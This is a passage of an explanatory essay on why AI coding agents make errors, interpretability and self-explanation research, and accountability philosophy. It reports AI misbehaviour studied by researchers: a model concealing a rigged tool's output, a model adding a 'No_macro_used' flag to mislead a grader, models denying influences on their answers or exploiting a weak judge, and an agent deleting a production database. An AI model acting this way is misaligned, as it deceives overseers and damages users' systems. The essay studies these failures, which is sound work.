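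Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether changing a description could change what the model did. Opus 4.6 tends to follow the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with one that ends in "rabbit", and the description at the end of the first line already mentions a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words in the description, then used the second copy to convert both versions into activations. When they added the difference to the model's own activations, the model ended the next line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This isn't very strong evidence, because adding a pattern for "mouse" might make the word more likely even if the model hadn't planned a rhyme.

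Another test avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and altered the activations to match, and the model gave odd numbers more often. A random change to the activations had less effect. The edit did not add a request for odd numbers, so the description probably referred to something that influenced the model's choice. However, the model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers could not reproduce it reliably through Anthropic's public service.

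The descriptions also contain many false statements. One description for the carrot poem quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that was not in the text. Statements about a general theme are right more often than specific details, and a statement is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. The rate of false statements did not fall with training.

Researchers can check a description's claims about the text by reading the text, but they have no such check for its claims about what the model was computing. The copy that writes the descriptions is itself a language model, so it might add a plausible inference that the activations do not contain. Like other post-hoc explanations, its descriptions may therefore be plausible but unfaithful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use them mainly to suggest hypotheses, which they test by other methods.

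### Errors that researchers have explained

These methods have explained some real errors, though mostly not in code. Lindsey and colleagues traced one way Haiku invents facts. By default, the model declines to answer questions about people, but features for familiar names suppress this default. When the researchers activated such features for an unknown name, Michael Batkin, the model answered that he played chess. It can also invent facts without this intervention if a name activates the features but the model has no other information about the person.

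Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced another error to the training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and even before the word "vodka", the only apparent hint of Russian in the user's message. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and later found such examples.

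Two cases are closer to the work of a coding agent. In the first, researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491, using a code tool they had secretly rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different number. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and circuit tracing supported this. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the question, and they later outweighed the features for the tool's result.

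In this case, the descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think the model registered the conflict as it answered and had not planned to deceive anyone. A log could not have shown this, and someone reading it might have suspected deliberate deception.

In the second case, Claude Mythos Preview had to write a script without macros (short commands that stand for longer pieces of code). It used one anyway and added a variable, `No_macro_used`, set to `True`. According to the descriptions, this was meant to mislead whoever graded the task, and no such plan appeared in the model's written output. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than in the arithmetic case because the researchers used a different model and the odd-number task to test whether hidden thoughts about grading can affect behaviour.

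None of these studies explains how an ordinary bug, such as the billing program's date comparison, came about. One obstacle is the time and computing power the methods require. Anthropic said in 2025 that understanding one traced prompt took a few hours of human work, even for prompts only tens of words long, and a coding agent may read 100,000 tokens before it makes an error. Training an autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B, a medium-sized model, took a day and a half on 16 specialised processors. Using one is also slow, because it writes about 500 tokens for each token it describes. Describing the agent's 100,000 tokens would take about 50 million tokens, so the researchers consider the method impractical for more than about 10,000 tokens of a log.

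The engineer could reduce the work by studying only the few tokens before `date`, to see whether the network had copied the old file or treated the stored times as local. If descriptions at several of those tokens mentioned local time, she could edit them to say UTC and alter the activations to match. A rise in the probability of `astimezone` would support the agent's claim that it had assumed local time. She would also need to test other changes of the same size for comparison, since almost any disturbance might make `date` less likely. A description that mentioned local time would not be enough evidence by itself, because a language model that has seen many time-zone bugs could guess it.

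It is unclear how far these methods will extend to harder cases. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that people's understanding of models may fall further behind what the models can do as they grow. They also doubt that current methods are enough for the most serious failures.

Most people who need an explanation cannot make these measurements. Crane could ask the agent at PocketOS why it had deleted the database, but only Anthropic could have examined the activations of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic would also have needed the full text that the model had processed, some of which was on Crane's computer.

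## Training models to report on themselves

If developers could train models to explain their errors accurately, users like Crane could investigate a failure by asking the model. But this training requires examples of correct explanations, and nobody can look up the true reason for a model's mistake.

### Using experiments as an answer key

Researchers avoid this problem by running an experiment first and treating its result as the correct answer. They then train the model to report such results when asked, and test it on new cases.

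Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, did this with mistakes that models make in ordinary use. One was a mistake in reading code. Gemma-3-27B, the medium-sized Google model, was explaining an animation script that contained this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

Gemma claimed that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9. The code picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so it returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the parameters were named `a` and `b`, so the original names evidently misled it. If asked whether its description would have changed with neutral names, the model should answer yes, and researchers can train it to do so.

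A second language model finds the odd behaviour and runs 5 to 15 of these experiments on it. Each investigation costs about $1 to $2, so researchers can collect thousands of examples. The second model also writes a theory of the cause, which may be wrong, but the yes-or-no answers don't depend on that theory because they come from running the first model again.

The billing engineer's test with the sentence about UTC could provide one such example. A useful agent would have to learn from many bugs like hers and then answer correctly about a new one.

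### Explaining itself or another model

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used this design to test what they call the privileged access hypothesis. It predicts that a model trained to explain its own computations will do so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. The researchers kept one model fixed as the target. They then trained a copy of the target and several other models to answer three kinds of question about it:

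| Question about the target | How the researchers found the answer | Trained copy of the target | Trained different model | Untrained copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of text activates this internal feature? | Automatic labels based on text that activates it | 76 | 70 | 40 |
| What happens to the output if some activations come from another prompt? | They swapped the activations | 64% | 54% | 5% |
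| What happens to the answer without the hint? | They removed the hint | 83% | 58% | 9% |

The first row gives a similarity score out of 100, and the others give the percentage of answers that were exactly right. The target was Llama-3.1-8B in the first row and Qwen3-8B in the other two, and each served as the "different model" for the other. Without training, Qwen predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the answer changed in roughly half.

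A model also needed fewer examples to learn about itself than another model needed to learn about it. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores at describing its own features, depending on the measure. Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its final scores at describing Llama's features, and those final scores were lower than Llama's. Using fewer examples could save money, because the descriptions used for training are expensive to produce.

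These results fit the hypothesis, but Singh and colleagues argue that the advantage follows from the architecture and isn't evidence of introspection. A copy of Llama already works with activations in Llama's own format, while a different model has to learn to convert them. The details of Li's results support this objection. Llama-3-8B, a separately released model with very similar activations, described the target's features as well as the copy did (77 against 76). The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 64, but 74 when the researchers first trained a conversion between the two models' activations.

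A copy of the target can answer the question about hints even more simply, by working out how it would answer without the hint and reporting any difference. This is called self-simulation, and a different model can't do it as well because it would often answer the original question differently. Something similar may help with swapped activations. When Li's team withheld those activations from the copy, it still gave exactly the right answer 60% of the time, more often than the different model did when given them.

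A stricter experiment could separate the effect of similarity between models from the effect of a model's access to its own state. Researchers could train two near-identical copies to have different hidden preferences, then give both the same information and have each copy describe itself and its twin. If each described itself better than its twin, a shared format could not explain the advantage. Singh and colleagues would also want evidence that the network represents its own state before calling this introspection in the strong sense. Such evidence could include the network using the same internal signal for another purpose, such as hedging an unreliable answer.

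Whether the billing agent introspects or simulates itself affects how far the engineer can trust it, even if she only cares whether it can tell her what would have prevented the bug. A model can easily simulate its answer to a multiple-choice question, but it is much less likely to simulate a two-hour programming task while answering a question about it.

### Stating hidden preferences

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave models random preferences, as Atkinson's team later did. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 5,000 choices by 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing an apartment. Each character's preferences were set by five weights between −100 and 100, which the models never saw.

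The models learned to make choices that largely matched the weights. In separate sessions, the researchers asked the models to state the weights without making a choice first, so that the models could not infer the weights from what they had just written. The researchers then trained the models to report the weights correctly for half of the characters, tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

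| Correlation of stated weights with those behind the choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model guessing the trained model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New characters, before training in reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New characters, after training in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

GPT-4o's rise from 0.54 to 0.74 means its statements accounted for about 55% of the variation in the weights, up from 29%. The original models could hardly guess the weights, so common sense doesn't explain the trained models' accuracy.

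Common sense could explain more of the result for the new characters. Nobody had given the models preferences for these characters, so their choices reflected what they already associated with, for example, Jean Valjean buying cereal. Another model might have similar associations. Training in reporting may have taught the models to express such guesses better as numbers. Comparing their reports with another model's guesses about the same choices would show how much more accurate the reports were.

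Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training a model to have a preference may also have taught it a description of that preference, which it could recall without introspecting. Such a model might correctly report that it favours high ceilings but be unable to explain why it picked `date` on a particular occasion.

### Naming the word that mattered

Models can also be trained to explain single decisions. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) used an attribution method to find the word that most influenced a model's answer. They replaced each word of a text in turn with a blank marker and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. For "I hate waking up early", which the model classified as negative, the most influential word might be "hate". They then trained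 models to name that word, blank it out, or replace it with one that would reverse the answer.

An explanation passed the test if making the change it indicated altered the model's answer. On short social media posts, the larger of the two models named a passing word 14.0% of the time before training and 25.5% afterwards. Its success rate at rewriting a post to reverse the answer rose from 30.3% to 59.5%. Scores improved in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and explanation type.

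The 25.5% is close to the pass rate for words chosen by the attribution method itself, which was only about 30% for this model. Often, no single word is enough to change an answer. Training on the posts transferred modestly to other tasks, raising the pass rate for named words by 7.2 percentage points on a task about pairs of sentences and by 4.4 points on news topics.

A model trained this way may learn the attribution method's mistakes. For example, if a post contains both "hate" and "awful", blanking out one word at a time may miss the influence of both. Removing only the old file or only the variable name could mislead the billing engineer in the same way. The test also works by removing words, so it may not reveal these mistakes.

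Researchers can check for this by testing explanations with a different kind of change from the one that produced the training answers. Doi and colleagues did this in part, and found that models that had learned only to name influential words also got better at rewriting sentences to reverse the answer. They also point out that a model trained on the posts named words like "hate" there but "Iraq" and "Google" in news stories, which suggests that it had not memorised a fixed list. However, someone who had never seen the model might pick the same words, so this doesn't show that the model had learned about itself.

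A model doesn't always learn the mistakes in its training answers. Li's team reviewed 100 feature descriptions that had received the lowest score and attributed about 44% of those scores to poor reference labels. One label described a feature as responding to technical language about computing, but the trained model had correctly said that it responds to comparisons, such as "rather than". A model can avoid scattered mistakes by learning the general pattern, but it will probably learn a mistake that appears throughout the data.

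### Detecting an influence and mentioning it

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) trained models to mention an influence in their explanations only when it changed their answers. Suppose a question says that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and a model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If the researchers insert the word "secretly", the model may instead answer that Jordan wanted to take credit. Its explanation should mention "secretly" if the answer changes and leave the word out if it doesn't. The model received a reward of 1 when its explanation followed this rule and 0 otherwise.

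The researchers scored the models by the correlation between whether the insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Half of the insertions changed the answer. A model that always or never mentioned the insertion would score 0. A model that was right 80% of the time, both when the insertion changed the answer and when it didn't, would score 0.6.

In the first attempt, models were trained to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. Scores rose from about 0 to 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen3-8B. But when these models had to explain their answers, they still tended not to mention the word's influence, and sometimes denied it. An engineer who asked an agent trained this way an open question might therefore learn less than one who asked directly about the old file.

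Rewarding the explanations worked better. The two models scored 0.54 and 0.40 for inserted words, and 0.66 and 0.61 for inserted opinions, such as a teacher's belief that the answer is A. The paper gives the same two opinion scores for yes-or-no training, so one pair may be an error. Scores reached 0.69 on question sets not used in training.

The models transferred little of this to other kinds of influence. After training on inserted words, Llama scored only 0.18 on opinions, and Qwen showed no transfer. Training on opinions did not help either model with inserted words. An agent that has learned to admit copying from old files might therefore still fail to mention a misleading comment.

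Some of the gain may also come from changes in the models' decisions. Before training, Cheah and colleagues recorded which insertions mattered, and they did not update these records as the models changed. A model could therefore raise its score by changing its decisions to fit the old records, without describing itself any better.

### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) checked a model's explanations against its current behaviour. They asked the model in one session how it behaves, observed it in another, and rewarded explanations that predicted the behaviour. Mayne's team used the same standard to evaluate explanations in its prediction tests.

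One experiment used 100 imaginary coins, each with a name and its own probability of landing heads. The researchers trained a model to write realistic sequences of flips for every coin, but told it the probabilities for only half of them. They then asked it for the other probabilities and rewarded answers that made its own flips more likely. For example, if the model wrote a sequence of seven heads and three tails, an answer of 0.7 would receive a higher reward than 0.5, because the sequence has a probability of about 0.0022 (0.7⁷ × 0.3³) under the first answer and about 0.0010 (0.5¹⁰) under the second.

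The researchers kept ten coins out of this training. On these coins, the match between stated probabilities and actual flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than giving the average for every coin. A model that had learned the true probabilities of all the other coins scored 0.62. Ten coins are too few to compare the two models precisely, but the first model clearly did not need the right answers to improve.

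Pres and colleagues also trained a model to describe which requests it would refuse. Another model used these descriptions to predict refusals, and its accuracy rose from 36% to 92%. When they instead trained the model's behaviour to fit its description, failures on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 15.0% to 0.5%.

For a coding agent, changing the behaviour may be better than changing the report. If the agent says that it converts stored times before comparing dates, the team would rather it did so than accurately reported that it doesn't. But changing the behaviour would make the agent's next program match its description without explaining the bug in the last one.

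### From planted hints to ordinary errors

Many training studies use planted hints because researchers know what they planted. Testing with these hints can exaggerate the benefit of training. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method by Hase and Potts that improved results by 35 percentage points in hint tests but by only 2 points on general benchmark questions.

Models were trained to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would have changed what they did. The training examples covered a wide range of behaviour, such as Gemma's mistake about the random numbers. The models' predictions improved substantially on new investigations, including some with prompts from a different source. They also improved on hint tests, although the training included no hint tests.

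The researchers also trained models to write open-ended explanations of their behaviour, but the results were weaker and mixed. This is a serious limitation for an engineer investigating an error. A yes-or-no prediction helps only if she already suspects a cause, and then she can often test it herself. She needs an open-ended explanation to find a cause she hadn't thought of.

Reading activations did not solve the problem either. Karvonen and colleagues gave a separate model three tools for this, including natural language autoencoders, and asked it to predict the effects of edits. None of the tools made its predictions more accurate than reading the conversation alone did. The autoencoders' descriptions usually mentioned both the detail the researchers later edited and the behaviour it affected, but they explicitly presented the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed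 the behaviour.

### Confessions

A developer can also train a model to admit that it did something wrong, even if nobody knows why it did so. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early test of this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, it is told to write a separate report that lists everything the answer was supposed to do, judges whether the answer did each thing, and notes any uncertainties. A second model scores the report only for honesty and completeness. This score does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting a fault.

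In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model added a word count after each sentence, but some counts were wrong. The opening sentence, marked "(12)", has 11 words. In its confession, the model wrote that it had not met the length requirement.

In tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a percentage of all cases, so the share of violations it failed to confess depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be about 9% if it broke them in half of the cases and 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

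According to OpenAI, nearly all the missed faults occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. This is plausible, but a model that concealed a fault could look the same as one that had not noticed it. Either way, the method does not reliably catch errors that the model does not recognise. It is better suited to catching false reports of success, such as a claim to have run tests that never ran.

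A model might also learn a habit of self-criticism, like DeepSeek V4's, without becoming more accurate. Researchers can test for this by asking for confessions about both faulty and faultless answers. A model that has learned only to sound candid will confess about as often in both cases. OpenAI counted confessions to faults that had not occurred, and says the model's confessions were usually accurate.

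OpenAI also deliberately trained a model with a weak, easily fooled judge. The model learned to exploit the judge, and its answers got worse by a stronger judge's standard. Although an equally weak judge scored its confessions, they became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly every failure to comply. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth is usually easier for a model than inventing a consistent story that will satisfy a judge.

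That makes sense for a model's reports of its actions, because a judge can check a false story against the log. It is less reassuring for reports of its reasons, because the log often contains no evidence that a reason was made up. A made-up reason may then be as easy to write as a true one.

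## Philosophical arguments: who can answer for an error

Even if training succeeded completely and the billing agent always gave the true reason for writing `last_charge.date()`, the customers in Tokyo would still have paid twice. Somebody has to refund them, and somebody else may have to insist that they do. Philosophers and political scientists disagree about who can answer for an error like this, and about how much an explanation contributes to accountability.

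### The parts of accountability

Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can question the account and judge it, and consequences may follow for the actor. A forum can be a person, such as a manager or a journalist, or a body, such as a court. Bovens was writing about European Union institutions, but the definition also fits a company that sends bills:

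| | The programmer | The coding agent | The company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct to explain | Writing the date comparison | Generating the date comparison | Approving the program after testing only London customers |
| Forum | Her manager and colleagues | Whoever types a question | Customers, card companies, regulators and courts |
| Source of the obligation | Her job | None, though training makes a reply likely | Its agreements with customers, and the law |
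| How it can answer questions | From memory and notes | From the saved text, with perhaps some access to its own processing | By ordering its staff to investigate |
| Possible consequences | A warning, a damaged reputation, the loss of her job | Developers may retrain or withdraw it | Refunds, fines, lost customers |

The agent will explain its errors whenever someone asks, but it isn't obliged to explain them to anyone. It is also unclear whether retraining is a consequence for the agent in the way that losing a job is for the programmer. Bovens distinguishes accountability from control. Control includes orders and financial incentives, which direct conduct without requiring anyone to explain it. Retraining a model, or adding a sentence about UTC to its instructions, is a form of control. These changes may prevent another double charge, but they don't give the customers anyone to complain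 to.

Justifying conduct is also different from explaining it. The company could explain exactly how the agent came to write `date` and still have no good reason for testing only London customers. Bovens points out that forums often apply different standards to the same conduct. A card company would probably care more about the missing test, while the programmer's colleagues might ask whether she followed good practice.

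Bovens argues that an actor who faces no possible consequences is only providing information. But the forum doesn't have to punish anyone, and consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity. Blameless postmortems are therefore compatible with accountability. GitLab did not punish the engineer who deleted its database, but it published what had gone wrong and so exposed itself to its users' judgement. A company can answer for an error while protecting an employee who gives an honest account of it.

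### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that there may be nobody who can justly answer for what some machines do. The argument has two premises:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it. She must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
2. Nobody has enough control over some of the things that learning machines do.

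It follows that nobody is responsible for those things. (The argument also assumes that the machine can't be responsible.)

Matthias supports the first premise with three cases. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down his house, he is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the user had no way to expect it. If a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with a 20-minute signal delay, and it falls into a hole, nobody is responsible and society bears the loss.

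The second premise rests on how learning machines work. Matthias imagines an elevator that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in a building and one day makes an executive wait half an hour and miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since it was installed. Matthias also discusses programs that write other programs, which put a layer of machine-generated code between the programmer and the product. The programmer becomes a "creator of software organisms" who does not know their exact code.

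One could reply that the second premise is false, at least for the billing bug. The elevator learns while people are riding in it, but a coding agent's weights normally stay fixed while it works. People can also read and run the program it writes before the program charges anyone. Matthias considers requiring a human to check the results of a machine that diagnoses lung cancer, but rejects the idea because the machine is meant for places without a pathologist. A software company usually has someone who can check the code. Nobody could have predicted the token `date`, but testing with one customer in Tokyo would have revealed the bug.

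This reply is weaker when an agent acts directly. Nobody had a chance to review the request that deleted the PocketOS database. People had control earlier, when they decided what the access token could do and how long a deletion could be undone. Crane did not know the token could delete data, so by Matthias's standard he had little control, and Railway, which designed the tokens, had more.

Another reply is that the first premise is false, because people can be responsible for taking a risk even if they can't predict the particular harm. Suppose a company knows that one in 50 of its agent's changes contains a serious fault, and it releases 200 changes a month without testing them. It should expect about four serious faults a month. It can't say which changes will contain them, but it has chosen to expose its customers to them.

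Matthias nearly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevator without a proper warning. He calls this a different point and adds that there may have been no safer elevator to sell. He also dismisses statistical predictions, because knowing that 97% of elevators work well doesn't guarantee that a particular one won't fail. But to be responsible for a risk, a company only needs to know enough to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

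Customers may also have someone to turn to even if both premises are true. Matthias treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, but a company can owe a refund even if nobody in it deserves blame. Bovens notes that a forum can hold an organisation to account as a single actor, without working out what each employee did. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, add that an accountable party need not have caused the harm directly. Society may choose a party because it can afford to pay or can explain what happened.

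These replies leave a much smaller gap. Suppose the company tested carefully, its reviewers did their jobs, and a rare fault still got through. The customers would get their money back, but they would have nobody to resent. The same thing can happen with code written entirely by people, so this kind of gap does not require a learning machine.

Matthias has since put more emphasis on power. According to The Irish Times (2023), he said that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. This is a different problem from the one in his original argument, because a company that ignores a regulator may have plenty of control over its machines, but it faces no forum strong enough to impose consequences.

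An organisation may also close the gap by blaming the wrong person. An article on AIhub discusses Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", a position in an organisation that absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs a collision. The colleague who approved the billing program could be in that position if she had ten minutes to review thousands of lines. According to the article, people in this position also correct many errors before any harm is done, and the system gets the credit for being reliable. A company that wants her to answer for the code has to give her enough time to review it and the authority to reject it.

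### How accountability weakened before language models

Many of these difficulties are older than coding agents. In 1996, when people wrote nearly all software by hand, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for computer systems. Cooper and colleagues revisit these barriers, and Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25* applies them to a radiation therapy machine whose faulty software injured and killed patients in the 1980s.

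The first barrier is that many people contribute to a system. Suppose a human programmer wrote the billing comparison, but another team chose to store times in UTC, a tester picked the London customers, and strangers maintained the date library. Nissenbaum observes that the most obvious cause of a mishap is often not where the important decisions were made. Bovens describes a similar problem in public bodies, where people often leave before anyone discovers that their ideas worked badly.

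People also tend to accept bugs as inevitable in any large program, which lets a company treat the double charge as bad luck. Cooper and colleagues point out that what counts as unavoidable changes over time, because better tools can make more bugs preventable. If a coding agent can write tests for twelve time zones in a few minutes, a company has less excuse for testing only one.

Machine learning can also make the excuse more convincing. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detection system that is expected to be right 94% of the time. Its developers can describe any wrong diagnosis as one of the expected 6%, even if a particular group of errors came from careless choices about data. In the same way, a company could call the billing bug one of the errors that language models inevitably make, even though the company chose to charge cards without a test.

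Blaming the computer is another barrier to accountability. Nissenbaum compared it to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since a bullet helps to cause a death but has no intentions. Coding agents make this more tempting because they produce confessions. The PocketOS agent's confession made the agent look like the culprit, which could easily have drawn attention away from the token's permissions.

*Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) reproduces a slide from a 1979 IBM presentation with the argument that "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision. The premise is reasonable on Bovens's definition, but the conclusion is stronger than necessary, because a company can let software decide whom to charge as long as the company answers for the decision.

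The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies have long claimed the benefits of owning their products while using licence terms to disclaim responsibility for the damage those products cause. A coding agent's developer can do the same, and so can a company that uses the agent to write software for others.

Agents make the first barrier worse by adding contributors, including the firm that trained the model and the programmers whose code it learned from. But they can also make it easier to trace what happened. A human team rarely records everything its members read and typed, whereas a complete agent log records everything the agent read and wrote. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through a machine-learning system as a solvable technical problem. A log can show who supplied the old file, who set the permissions and who approved the result, but people still have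 to decide how to divide the responsibility.

### Whether people and models make different kinds of error

Chacón Sartori (2025) argues in *Architectures of Error* that coding errors by people and models have fundamentally different origins even when they look alike. Human errors come from limits of attention, memory and reasoning, from bias, and sometimes from malice. Model errors come from statistical patterns in the training data and from the random choice of tokens. He concludes that teams should test the two kinds of code differently, and that the people who check and integrate a model's code should answer for it.

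Chacón Sartori's claim is partly conceptual: answering for an error in the human sense requires intention and an understanding of consequences, and a model has neither. A more accurate model would not refute this, because his objection is not about accuracy. Someone could reject his account of intention or argue that accountability requires something else. Under Bovens's definition, the more obvious problem is that the model has no obligation to account to anyone for its errors.

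His other claims are empirical, and some are too strong. He writes that current models cannot assess the limits of their own knowledge or explicitly signal "I don't know". But at least one model can signal ignorance. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default to answer questions about people, and answers only when features for a familiar name suppress that default.

A language model doesn't reliably indicate when it lacks information. By default it declines to describe an unknown person, but a familiar name can suppress that default even when the model has no other information about the person, and the model may then invent facts. A model that does decline may still write `last_charge.date()` without mentioning that it never checked how the database stores times.

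Chacón Sartori also writes that a model cannot recognise its failures by itself, because people have to define what counts as a failure. Yet the agents in Zhao's study often recovered from errors in their successful runs. He could reply that error messages and tests designed by people alerted the agents. But programmers rely on error messages too. The billing programmer would probably not have found her bug by reflection alone, since she had no reason to think of Tokyo.

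His argument about training data is stronger. He imagines a script that accidentally replaces a C++ command with Python's `print` throughout a model's training data, so that the model learns to write faulty C++. Something similar happened to the early version of Opus 4.6 that answered English questions in Russian, apparently because of badly translated training examples. A human programmer could also learn a wrong command from a bad textbook, but her colleagues would probably not all have read it. Everyone who uses the same model may receive the same error.

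The different origins do not by themselves show that the finished code needs different tests. The three billing lines charge Tokyo customers twice no matter who wrote them, and the same test catches the bug. Knowing the origin can help a team guess what else may be wrong. A team that knows a programmer was interrupted might check the other lines she wrote that afternoon, while a team that suspects a common pattern in the training data might search every program the agent has written. To find out whether agents need different tests overall, researchers would have to compare the bugs that people and agents introduce on the same tasks. Chacón Sartori offers a philosophical framework and does not provide such data.

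### Explaining the line and defending it

Sarkar's argument that models cannot explain themselves also has a conceptual part and an empirical part. The conceptual part is that a model without access to its earlier computation can describe it accurately only by luck. Sarkar calls descriptions made without this access "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they seem to describe. The empirical part is that models do lack this access. Lindsey's injection of the word "bread" and the Mayne team's comparison between models have since made that doubtful.

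This evidence affects what a developer should tell users, although it doesn't make a model's explanation trustworthy. Sarkar proposes that a model, when asked for an explanation, say that it is incapable of explaining its own behaviour. A more accurate warning would be that the explanation may not describe what produced the answer.

Sarkar contrasts exoplanations with explanations that a separate method, such as LIME or SHAP, computes from the model's actual behaviour. These explanations can still be unfaithful. LIME gave a false account of the disguised racist classifier even though it ran the classifier to produce its scores.

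His best-known example, which involves a different failure, is of lawyers in New York who submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered yes. This was a false statement about the world, which the lawyers could have checked in a legal database without knowing how the model worked. A court later sanctioned the lawyers, who had signed the brief and could be made to answer for it.

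Sarkar accepts that a model's statements can help people evaluate its output, and this is useful for accountability. A forum may want to know both what caused the agent to write the comparison and whether there was any good reason to accept it. A reviewer can judge a justification without knowing whether it is a faithful explanation. For example, if the agent argued that the comparison is safe because the database stores local times, she could check the database and find that the argument is wrong.

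### Whether machines should be more transparent than people

People also give unreliable accounts of their own reasons, as the psychological studies found. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics of opaque systems often overlook this and hold machines to an unrealistically high standard. They support a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but object to the idea that a good explanation has to reveal the machine's inner workings.

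Zerilli and colleagues rely on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of explaining behaviour. For the billing agent, a physical explanation would describe electric currents in a chip, and a design explanation would describe the network's layers and weights. An intentional explanation would say that the agent treated the stored times as local because it believed they were. People usually explain one another's behaviour in the third way. Zerilli and colleagues think machines' behaviour should also be explained this way, and that more technical detail often makes an explanation less useful.

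They criticise a 2018 report by a UK House of Lords committee, which suggested delaying some uses of neural networks until the systems could fully explain their decisions. If people can't meet that standard either, the delay could keep a system that makes better decisions out of use for no good reason.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) defend a double standard that requires more transparency for decisions made by software than for those made by people. Their example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. Software on the Boeing 737 Max repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The intentional explanation, that the system believed the nose was too high, is true in a sense but leaves out what investigators most needed to know, that the design relied on a single sensor. They argue that decisions with serious effects should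 be as transparent as is reasonably feasible. Engineers can inspect and change software more easily than a brain, so they should have to explain more about it.

Their other argument concerns systems for which no intentional explanation is available. A network that recognises dogs may rely on a complicated combination of pixel values that matches no human concept. On Dennett's account, attributing a belief to a system makes sense only if it helps predict what the system will do. If no belief helps, describing the system's beliefs does not explain its behaviour.

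This gives the billing engineer a way to test the agent's statement that it assumed local time. If the agent held something like that belief, telling it that the database stores UTC should change what it writes. Mayne's team ran a similar test on yes-or-no decisions and found that models' explanations helped predict their behaviour, though they removed at most 36.5% of the predictor's errors. Intentional explanation can therefore account for some of what language models do, but many of their decisions may be beyond it.

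Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that people and machines are equally opaque, but argues that opacity is more dangerous in machines. Human minds evolved slowly and work in broadly similar ways, so people know roughly what to expect from one another. AI systems change quickly and differ in their data and goals. They may, for instance, find new ways to discriminate and to hide it. Hill concludes that there is no double standard, because people who were as varied and unpredictable as AI systems should face the same demand for transparency.

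Each side depends on facts that vary from case to case. Zerilli and colleagues' argument holds only if models' reasons are about as useful in practice as people's. That is doubtful for current coding agents, because people in the study of homes and films clearly outperformed observers at describing their own choices, while models had only a small advantage over other models. But the studies used different measures, and nobody has compared programmers' and agents' explanations of the same bugs.

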